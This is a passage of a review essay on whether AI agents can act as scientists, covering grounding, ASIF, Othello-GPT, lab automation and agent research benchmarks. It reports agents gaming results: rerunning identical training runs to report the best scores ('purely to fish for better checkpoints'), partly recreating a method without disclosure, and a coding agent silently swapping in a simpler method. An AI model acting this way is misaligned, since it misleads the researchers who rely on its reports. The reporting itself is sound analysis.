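The 1.5% for scaffolds applies only to the two simple ones in the study, as Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge. A scaffold that takes over part of the reasoning can matter far more, as the search program did for Qwen3.8 in ZendoWorld. The share due to reasoning ability also depends on which models the researchers chose, and would have been smaller for three models of more similar ability.

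All three models are now well behind the best. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that stronger models reason in much the same way as weaker ones, but know more and execute more accurately. Their own table partly contradicts this, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a refuted belief three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models may have improved further, but measuring by how much would require new tests.

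The paper says that agents fail to adapt their reasoning to the task "as a human practitioner would", but it reports no results from people on the same tasks. Human scientists might not meet its standard either. Most people in Wason's experiment looked only for confirmation, and working researchers also neglect results and defend favourite ideas. However, in ZendoWorld, the nearest human comparison, people's guesses fitted the known evidence better than those of most agents. A direct test would require chemists to think aloud as they worked, because a laboratory notebook leaves out most of the reasoning that an agent's trace contains.

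### Whether a sound result needs a sound process

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it", but an outside check can justify it. A mathematical proof is valid if every step follows, however its author found it, and a program called a proof assistant can check each step. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, argue that a discovery is trustworthy when an outside verifier, not the model's own judgment, decides what counts. The computer-checked proofs that AI produced in 2026 meet this standard even if the agents that found them reasoned carelessly.

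Few sciences have a perfect way to check hypotheses, and when the check is imperfect, the quality of the reasoning behind the hypotheses matters a great deal. Suppose a test accepts every true hypothesis and 10% of false ones. If one in ten of an agent's hypotheses is true, only 53% of those that pass will be true. If better reasoning makes half of its hypotheses true, the figure rises to 91%. With a perfect test, it would be 100% in both cases.

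This problem has already arisen in laboratory science. Ding and colleagues note that the automated laboratory A-Lab reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, and that other researchers later questioned how it had identified them. The developers of the chemistry agent ChemCrow found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

Readers also need to know about the process because a finished paper may not show how many attempts came before it. An agent that tries ten independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 5% chance of producing an apparent effect, has a 40% chance of finding at least one. A reader who sees only that result cannot tell it from a real discovery. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% provided the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run.

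## Does an artificial scientist need senses beyond text?

A program can check a mathematical result using symbols alone, but checking a result in most other sciences requires an observation, which may be an image, a spectrum or an instrument reading. Norelli therefore lists "full multimodality" among the things language models still lacked in 2023.

Two logically independent claims support giving an artificial scientist senses beyond text. The first is that a system exposed only to symbols cannot know what any of them stand for. The second is that a scientist who cannot read a graph or a microscope image will miss much of the evidence.

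### Symbols defined by other symbols

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A person who already speaks another language might just manage it, as scholars have when deciphering ancient scripts with the help of their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for a person with no first language, because every definition leads only to more unexplained words.

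Harnad's solution is to build symbols from the senses. An iconic representation is a copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina, and lets a person judge how similar two views are. A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things a person might confuse with them, and the name "horse" attaches to this representation. People can then learn other words from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is by being told that it looks like a striped horse. On this account, only a basic set of words needs a direct connection to the senses.

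*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he expected neural networks to be part of the solution. Language models are neural networks, but one trained only on text has no sensory input from which to learn Harnad's categories, so his worry still applies.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of things people use those expressions to communicate. Text contains only expressions, so they conclude that a system trained on text alone cannot learn the relation.

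They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to two English speakers stranded on separate islands until it can predict their replies. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can send back a compliment, but it could not build the catapult because it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. When the islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

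A current language model would give sensible advice about the bear, because it has learned from what many people have written about bears, while the octopus had overheard only two people. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say. Their argument looks weak as a prediction about behaviour, now that models solve problems nobody had solved before. It is stronger as an argument about reference, the ability to pick out the coconut from a row of objects.

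Another of their examples tests reference more precisely. A system trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many dogs are jumping. Its training never showed which pictures the word "dog" goes with.

Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from data that include such connections, for example captioned photographs or programs with their inputs and outputs. Leading models now process images as well as text, so the strict form of the argument no longer applies to them. How much connection a system needs remains an open question.

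### Connecting pictures with captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned the connection between images and text from 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each is a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions.

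To classify a new photograph, a user writes a caption for each possibility, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. CLIP therefore acts as an interpreter, as in a Critical Rationalist Network, because it scores how well a sentence fits an observation. But what it learned from the 400 million pairs is spread through the weights of both encoders, where nobody can find and correct a single association.

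*ASIF* (Norelli, Fumero and colleagues, 2022) connects pictures and text without any further training. It starts with one encoder trained only on images and another trained only on text. Their embeddings cannot be compared directly because the encoders were trained separately, so ASIF uses a collection of captioned images as reference points. This works because similar images tend to have similar captions.

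Each new item gets a description made of its similarities to the n reference items of the same kind:

r(x) = [sim(x, x₁), sim(x, x₂), …, sim(x, xₙ)].

Here sim is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. ASIF compares a new photograph with the reference photographs, and each candidate caption with the reference captions. It then chooses the caption whose list of similarities best matches the photograph's list.

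Suppose there are three reference pairs, and the new photograph shows a puppy in the sea. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| Reference pair | New photograph and reference photograph | "A puppy in the waves" and reference caption | "A kitten on a cushion" and reference caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog on a beach | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A cat on a sofa | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A boat at sea | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

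ASIF treats the photograph's list, (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), as if it were the list for the photograph's ideal caption. The cosine similarity between this list and the puppy caption's list is 0.997, against 0.62 for the kitten caption, so ASIF chooses the puppy without either encoder comparing a picture with a sentence.

The full method also keeps only the k largest similarities in each list, sets the others to zero, and raises the ones it keeps to a power p. With k = 2 and p = 2, the scores in the example become 0.998 and 0.13, which makes the choice much clearer. The researchers used 1.6 million pairs, with k = 800 and p = 8.

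ASIF labelled 60.9% of photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. CLIP scored 68.6% with its 400 million pairs, and a version of CLIP with 15 million pairs scored 31.3%. ASIF had an advantage in this comparison because its image encoder had already trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. It scored 53.0% with an image encoder trained without labels.

### What the pairs contribute

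Norelli also tested ASIF on satellite images from ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. ASIF scored 29.4% and CLIP 54.1%. Norelli suggests that CLIP did better because its much larger training set contained more satellite images. Norelli then added 100 captioned satellite images to ASIF's reference pairs, and ASIF's accuracy rose to about 82% without any change to the encoders. Such an update takes seconds.

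The result does not show that ASIF is better than CLIP at classifying satellite images, because CLIP never received the 100 pairs and would have needed further training to use them. The pairs also gave ASIF an average of ten examples per class, so it could do well by finding the example that looked most like the new image.

The experiment does show that people can change how a system interprets images by editing its examples. They can also trace each decision to specific examples. When ASIF recognised a triumphal arch in a simplified run with k = 23, Norelli could list the 23 reference photographs responsible, and found that one of the pairs was faulty. Deleting that pair would correct the system without disturbing the rest of it, whereas nobody could remove a learned error from OLIVAW's weights this way. If the captions had been file names such as "IMG_20180823.jpg", ASIF could not have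 named the arch, however good its encoders were.

The encoders contribute more than Norelli suggests in concluding that they can be treated as "mere sensors", with the image-caption pairs supplying the meaning. The image encoder already places photographs of arches close together, and the text encoder learned from more than a billion sentences which descriptions are alike. The pairs link these two sets of similarities. If an image encoder gave healthy and diseased tissue almost the same embedding, adding captions would do little to separate them. ASIF also chooses only from captions that people give it, so it cannot produce a caption that nobody has listed.

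Still, ASIF comes close to Bender and Koller's imaginary system, which had separate text and photographs, with some labelled examples added. Its success suggests that they were right that such a system lacks a connection between the two, but that it can learn one from far fewer examples than CLIP used. With only 10,000 labelled examples, ASIF reached 18% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would score 0.1%. This fits Harnad's view that only some of a language's words need to be grounded in the senses. The result does not address what a speaker intends to communicate, which is the other part of Bender and Koller's definition.

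### A board learned from written moves

Text alone can also teach a network more about the world than the octopus story suggests. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on written records of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The records contained only the names of squares, such as C5 or D6, with no picture of the board and no statement of the rules.

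After training, the model's top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. Finally, they altered the activity until the probe's output for a disc changed from one colour to the other. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, so the network was using this information.

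An internal board is useful to a network because whether a move is legal depends on which discs earlier moves have flipped, and keeping track of the board is an efficient way to work that out. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the board is easier to read from the network as "mine" and "yours" than as black and white.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models. They tried to map one model's internal representations onto another's without being told which parts corresponded, and the match was up to 99% accurate. They present this as a counterexample to the arguments of Bender and Koller and of Harnad.

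That goes too far, because all the matched networks had learned from written moves. The result shows that different networks find the same structure, but not how that structure maps onto a physical board. Othello's starting position looks the same after a half-turn, so the move records don't determine which of two opposite corners of a real board is A1. One photograph of a game in progress, together with its move record, would usually show which corner it is. A network can learn the structure from text, and a few examples from outside the text can then connect it to the world, much as the pairs do in ASIF.

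The internal board is also imperfect. After training on all the random games, Yuan and Søgaard's networks predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but about 3% to 6% of the time when they had to predict two moves in a row. After training on a smaller set of real competitive games, they made errors 3% to 14% of the time for one move and 22% to 37% for two. Vafa and colleagues found that when Othello networks extrapolate from a little new information, they tend to rely on which moves are legal next. Such a network may therefore have trouble distinguishing two positions that have the same legal moves.

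Othello suits text unusually well because the list of moves completely determines the board. A written account of a chemistry experiment is rarely enough to work out everything about what is in the flask. Norelli also thinks that a comprehensive model of the world will probably require data other than text.

### Whether language could be enough for science

By contrast, *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, June 2026) argues that if AI scientists succeed, this will suggest that scientific reasoning can emerge from systems based mainly on language, without explicit models of the world. People have described so much of the world in writing that text may serve as a compressed record of it, and a neural network may be able to reason using that record. The paper compares the idea to flight, where inventors tried flapping wings for centuries before fixed wings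 worked.

The argument depends on AI scientists succeeding, and Jimenez and colleagues add that explicit world models need not become obsolete. One of their examples is Denario, a team of AI agents that identified hidden symmetries in certain modified theories of gravity. This is good evidence that an AI system can reason about physics without observing physical events. But the theories were already written as formulas, so the example is only weak evidence about whether an AI system can interpret a new observation.

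Othello-GPT also weakens the conclusion they would draw from a language model's success. It formed a model of the board although nobody had built one into it. A language model might likewise make a series of discoveries because training on text had given it a good model of the world. Its success would show only that developers did not have to design that model themselves.

In *Building an AI Polymath*, Ho (2026) argues that real discoveries require data from telescopes, temperature and pressure sensors, medical scanners and simulations. Ho considers papers and ordinary photographs insufficient because instrument data include long series of measurements and extreme ranges of values, and make sense only with information about how the instrument was calibrated. Astronomers have already built models that combine 39 kinds of observation of more than 200 million objects.

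Ho also reports that AI models of fluids did better at aerodynamics or astrophysics if they had first trained on other data, such as simulations of oceans or biological fluids. Measurements therefore contain patterns that carry over from one field to another. But a language model may not have to learn from the measurements directly. An agent can use tools as some of its senses, by writing a program to analyse the measurements or calling a specialised model.

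### Reading figures and laboratory evidence

In 2024, models that accepted images were still poor at reading scientific ones. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B Vision. The table gives their average accuracy on some of the tasks.

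| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching a hand-drawn molecule to its written formula | 80% |
| Recognising laboratory equipment | 77% |
| Finding the strongest peak in an X-ray diffraction pattern | 74% |
| Judging laboratory safety, such as which of two set-ups is more hazardous | 46% |
| Interpreting mass spectra and nuclear magnetic resonance spectra | 35% |
| Ranking the peaks in an X-ray diffraction pattern | 28% |
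| Interpreting images from an atomic force microscope | 24% |

The models could often recognise a single object or feature but did badly when they had to compare several. They did better with text than with images every time Alampara and colleagues tested them on the same information in both forms. For the positions of X-ray peaks, the improvement was nearly 35%. Some of the agents in ZendoWorld also did better with text.

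By 2026 the best models could read graphs fairly well. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models for 1,119 values from figures in biology papers and checked the answers against the papers' released data.

| Model | Within 5% of the true value | Within 2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 38.2% |
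| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.0% | 29.3% |

Small errors matter when a scientist uses the readings in further calculations. If one reading is 5% too high and another is 5% too low, their ratio can be off by more than 10%.

Many errors came from converting a position on the page into a number. Eight of the 16 models read one bar as exactly 4, the last label on the axis, although the bar clearly extended past it to 4.99. Models also misread logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. If a reading is off by a fraction d of the distance between 100 and 1,000, the answer is wrong by a factor of 10ᵈ. One model gave 300 for a point at about 253, an error of 19%, although the two positions are only 7.5% of that distance apart. To get within 2% of the correct value, a reader has to place the point to within 0.9% of that distance.

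The benchmark probably makes figures look easier to read than they usually are, because an AI agent chose the clearest value in each panel and dropped questions where its own reading was far from the released data. Careful reading of figures already has scientific uses. While checking the questions, the researchers found eight figures that did not match their source data.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the source tables, instead of the figures, to an agent that could write code. Its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.4%, and the cost fell by 72%. For published measurements, a machine may therefore gain more from having the numbers than from better vision. Source tables don't help when the evidence has not yet been recorded as numbers, as with tissue under a microscope or crystals forming in a flask. Someone then has to decide what to record, and a machine that relies on a written description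 cannot detect what the description leaves out.

Models are still much worse at making decisions from laboratory evidence than at reading graphs. *LabOPBench* (2026) gave eight models 756 questions about laboratory work, with images and other evidence from the experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.8%, GPT-5.5 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.9%. The models had no outside tools, and stronger models have since appeared. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the open-ended answers, including their own, using marking schemes written by experts.

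These scores depend on both vision and decision-making, so they don't measure how much improving vision would help. Better vision would not have helped in the earlier example, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that a spectrum ruled out its proposed molecule but submitted the molecule anyway.

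## Must an artificial scientist choose and run its own experiments?

Working scientists have to decide for themselves what evidence to collect before they can interpret it. In Odeen, the researchers made most of that decision for the machine by choosing 22 of each game's 32 structures to rule out every wrong rule.

Choosing an experiment and carrying it out are separate abilities. A scientist can make a great discovery without doing either, as Kepler did when he worked out the planets' orbits largely from Tycho Brahe's observations. But Kepler needed Brahe to choose and make those observations, and a machine that relied on people in the same way would not be autonomous.

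### What a well-chosen experiment adds

Reading more text eventually stops helping. Norelli borrows a thought experiment from the journalist Timothy B. Lee about a physics student whose test scores rise with every textbook page she reads. Her progress levels off when she starts a PhD, because no textbook contains what she now needs to find out, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from her earlier scores that she will overtake Einstein. A language model that had learned everything in print would be in the same position, but experiments can supply information that nobody has written down.

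Experiments can also separate causes that look identical in existing records. Suppose a chemist's records show that 80 of 100 batches that turned blue reacted quickly, compared with 20 of 100 that stayed clear. The impurity that turns batches blue may speed up the reaction, or heat may both speed up the reaction and produce the impurity. If nobody recorded the temperature, both explanations fit the records, and more records of the same kind won't help distinguish them.

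The chemist can find out whether the impurity or heat is the cause by adding the impurity to batches picked at random. If the impurity is the cause, about 80% of them will react quickly. If heat is the cause, about 50% will, the same as for all the batches together. In symbols, P(fast | blue) is 0.8 either way, but P(fast | do(blue)) is 0.8 if the impurity is the cause and 0.5 if heat is. The "do" means that someone made the batch blue instead of finding it that way.

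Observation can sometimes replace an experiment. Military service cut some Korean Go players off from AI programs, which let researchers compare them with players who still had access, though no one had set up the comparison. Astronomers cannot intervene on stars, but they still choose where to point their telescopes.

Expected information gain measures how useful such a choice is likely to be. Let H be the uncertainty about which hypothesis h is true, in bits:

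H = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h).

The expected information gain of an experiment x is the average amount by which its result y will reduce that uncertainty:

EIG(x) = H(before) − Σ P(y | x) H(after result y).

If all 24,794 of Odeen's rules are equally likely, H is log₂ 24,794, or about 14.6 bits. A yes/no test can provide at most 1 bit, which it does when half the remaining rules predict "yes" and the test never errs. The first such test leaves 12,397 rules, the second about 6,200 and the fifteenth only one. Finding the rule takes more tests when each provides less information, as the table shows. The figures in the table's second and third rows are lower limits.

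| Kind of test | Expected gain per test | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the rules in half | 1 bit | 15 |
| Splits the rules in half, but gives a wrong answer 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | About 28 |
| Has only a 10% chance of one of its answers | 0.47 bits | About 31 |
| Singles out one rule at a time | Almost 0 at first | About 12,400 on average |

An unpredictable result can be uninformative. Nobody can predict a coin toss, but its expected information gain is zero because each outcome has the same probability under every hypothesis.

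Fifteen tests would be enough only if the player could always find a structure that split the remaining rules evenly. No test can distinguish two rules that mean the same thing. Choosing tests carefully also matters less when they are free, though in most laboratories each test takes money and time. In ZendoWorld, the purpose-built agent did almost as well with random scenes as with carefully chosen ones.

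### From Adam to the A-Lab

According to King, Jan Żytkow and colleagues were the first to have an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. The robot Adam, whose discoveries King's group published in 2009, went further by choosing its experiments. It studied which genes in baker's yeast carry the instructions for particular enzymes. Adam stored its background knowledge and rival hypotheses as statements in logic. It chose an experiment that would help distinguish between the hypotheses, ran it with robotic equipment, and updated the probability of each hypothesis. A typical experiment compared the growth of normal yeast with that of a strain missing one gene. Removing the gene is an intervention, like adding the blue impurity.

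King's group had already reported in 2004 that its method for choosing experiments reached the answer at about a third of the cost of always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth of the cost of choosing at random.

A second robot, Eve, searched for drugs by testing some compounds, using the results to predict which others might work, and testing those next. King traces today's "self-driving laboratories" to Eve, and AI scientists to Adam. A self-driving laboratory mainly searches for the best material or molecule within limits that people set, and it can succeed without explaining why that material or molecule works.

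Language models have made such systems more flexible. Coscientist, a 2023 system, could search the internet, read the documentation for laboratory equipment and write code to run the equipment. A chemist could therefore describe a task in English, whereas Adam's developers had to express its field of biology in formal logic.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory shows what can go wrong when a machine also judges its own results. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified the products from X-ray diffraction patterns. If a recipe failed, the software could try another.

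In 2024 Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues argued that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They considered its automated analysis unreliable and thought that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known materials in which different metal atoms occupy the same positions at random. In the A-Lab's targets those atoms are regularly ordered, but the two kinds of material can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

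The dispute is about what the robots made, not whether they carried out the work. Misidentifying a product would also affect the choice of later experiments, because if a laboratory records a failure as a success, it will stop working on that target and may base other recipes on the error.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), by Ada Fang, Marinka Zitnik and colleagues, reports that AI scientists have produced several findings that laboratories later confirmed, but calls the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". Programs in mathematics can generate and check huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost, but each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Fang and colleagues propose a system in which AI updates the hypotheses and human scientists choose the experiments.

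### Whether the machine needs a body

*Intelligent Science Laboratory Requires the Integration of Cognitive and Embodied AI* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fully automating science will require robots that can perceive and adapt. Most automated laboratories follow fixed procedures, so they cannot test a hypothesis that calls for a procedure nobody programmed. General-purpose robots are more adaptable, but researchers mostly test them on rigid, opaque objects. A laboratory robot has to handle transparent glassware, judge the level of a liquid and insert a pipette to the right depth. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also points out that an agent confined to a computer cannot handle biological samples.

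These are good reasons for a scientist in the physical sciences to have some way of acting on matter, but it need not be a general-purpose robot. Adam used specialised equipment, which was enough for its narrow subject. A machine could also send instructions to human technicians. By the definition in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, this would make it a co-scientist, because people would still run the experiments. That seems too strict, since many senior scientists leave the laboratory work to others and are still considered scientists. A machine that decided every step and relied on people only to carry out the work would have most of the agency that matters.

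An artificial scientist that relies on people to run its experiments may miss things they notice. A technician may leave out an odd smell or an unexpected colour because nobody asked about it. Fixed equipment records only what its designers thought to measure. An adaptable robot might notice more, but only if its software could recognise that something unexpected mattered.

Simulations can replace some physical experiments. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's simulation of a game, and its strategy then worked in the real game. It takes few resources to practise or to discard bad ideas this way. But a simulation built from existing data may be inaccurate under conditions the data don't cover, which are often the ones a scientist wants to investigate.

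Machine-learning experiments run entirely on computers, so the field is a useful test of how much lacking a body holds back an artificial scientist. If a body were the only thing agents lacked, they should already be good machine-learning researchers.

### Planning experiments and exploring

In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues used 300 papers from leading machine-learning conferences to test how well language models plan experiments. They gave each model a paper's research problem, related work and method, and asked it to design the experiments. GPT-5.2 compared each plan with the paper's own and gave up to five points for each of six parts: the main experiments, the ablations (which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes), further analyses, datasets, baselines and measures of success. An invented dataset or an unsuitable measure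 scored zero for that part.

The models averaged 14.81 out of 30. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best with 18.62, and Grok-4 did worst with 12.55. The models were better at deciding what kinds of experiment a paper needed than at filling in the details. Claude scored 4.62 out of 5 for further analyses but 2.01 for datasets, and no model reached 3 for datasets, baselines or measures. Web search did not significantly change the total scores of five of the seven models, and it lowered GPT-5.2's from 18.22 to 16.77.

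These scores partly measure resemblance to the original paper. Two good research teams might choose different datasets, and the study has no human scores to show how much experts would differ. GPT-5.2 was both a judge and one of the models tested, and stronger models have since been released. The study covers only the initial plan, but much of a scientist's skill lies in choosing the next experiment after an unexpected result.

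*AdaExploreBench* tests that second skill. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) put eight models in simulated jobs in finance, health care, cybersecurity and manufacturing. For each case, a model chooses one of four response strengths. A hidden rule, based on a few of the case's features, determines which is best. Between batches of cases, the model can invent test cases and see how well each option would do. At some point the rule changes without warning. One relevant feature is replaced by another, and a third starts to have the opposite effect. The model then has to realise that its old knowledge no longer works and investigate again.

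The table gives results for five of the models. Calibrated accuracy is 0% for random choices and 100% for perfect ones, with partial credit for nearly optimal choices. The last column shows how well each model identified what had changed in the rule.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different test cases per game | Recognition of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% |
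| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 6.3% |

The weakest models hardly explored, but of the three best models, the one that ran the most tests did worst. What a model learned from its tests therefore mattered more than how many it ran, as the theory of information gain would predict. Average accuracy rose by 6.2 points when the rule stayed the same, and by 9.4 points when the models could also look back at all their earlier cases.

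Wang and colleagues conclude that models are better at using evidence than at obtaining it. The 9.4 points don't quite prove this, because models with access to past cases had more evidence in total and also needed to collect less of it themselves. A cleaner test would give one model the test cases another had chosen, keeping the number of cases the same.

### Agents on whole research projects

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper with little human help. Six Gemini 2.5 Pro agents handled stages such as proposing hypotheses, planning experiments and judging the results. Claude Code, an Anthropic programming agent, wrote the software and ran the experiments.

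Three of the attempts failed. One was meant to combine two existing methods so that a program could plan ahead in an unpredictable environment. When training hit a time limit with only 1% of the steps complete, the programming agent replaced the planned method with a simpler, standard one. The new program could run but no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift" and saw it in all three failures.

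The fourth attempt examined a way to detect prompts that trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The method didn't work well, and the paper explained why. A conference for AI-written research accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 submissions. The researchers estimated that the AI did at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing. But people helped select the four ideas, consulting the researchers whose papers inspired them, and decided when to abandon most of the failed experiments. Those decisions are important to the research but take little of the working time.

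A success at a conference may also hide many unsuccessful submissions, and reviewers may know little about the exact question. To avoid both problems, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used two NeurIPS conference submissions that were not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's research question, then asked that paper's authors to review the agent's work. One question was how to control the personas that a language model adopts, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data.

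The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, access to powerful processors and the open web, and tools that reviewed its drafts. They did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who also noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. Even so, these authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

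The agents failed mainly in deciding what to do next. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, based on small, weak experiments, and neither changed direction fundamentally afterwards. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. Their automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

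Dropping an idea after a weak experiment is a mistake, as a calculation shows. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and a test gives a false positive 5% of the time.

| Chance of detecting a true effect | Probability the hypothesis is true after a negative result | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 0.09 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.62 bits |

The weak test hardly changes the odds, so an agent that gives up after running it has learned very little. The stronger test is about seven times as informative, and these agents could have run larger experiments.

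The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on their questions, and no human team tried to answer them in six days. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but the reviewers' preferences alone are unlikely to explain scores this low. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and found nearly all the same problems.

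Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI that has a numerical target. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen that method, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

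Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. By a more generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35%, but it made training much slower and seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned.

Both agents also repeated almost identical training runs and reported the best scores. This can make a useless method look good, because the best of ten identical runs scores, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical one. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents tended to abandon attractive claims too readily. The difference may be because Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score.

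Newer models that probably knew the published method still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating the method without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement it but gave up after several negative results, much as the agents in the other study dropped good ideas too early.

Epoch's comparison is harsh on the agents because it uses a method that succeeded and leaves out the human projects that failed. An ordinary research team with the same resources might not match that method either. The result is good evidence that these agents could not reliably produce such an innovation, but it doesn't show that they were worse than a typical researcher.

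### How an AI can lead a quarter of the work

These failures seem hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic published the estimate in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude led 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the task from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for full autonomy. "Led" means level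 4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it reached level 5.

Claude may have misjudged its own contribution, and outsiders have not yet checked the figure. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data.

The estimate could be accurate even though the research projects failed. An agent can lead a task, such as making a program faster, without deciding that the task is worth doing. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study would have scored well on many tasks, because they did the engineering without help. Their projects failed because of a few bad decisions about which ideas to test, how thoroughly to test them and when to start again. A measure that covers thousands of tasks can give such decisions little weight.

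Evidence about speed supports the same conclusion. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the rest, so the true figure could be higher. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its research was significantly faster with AI, though not yet twice as fast.

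AI's limits in research are changing quickly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training program run faster, and those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. None of the research projects above used the latest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested two of these models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

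### A scientist without goals

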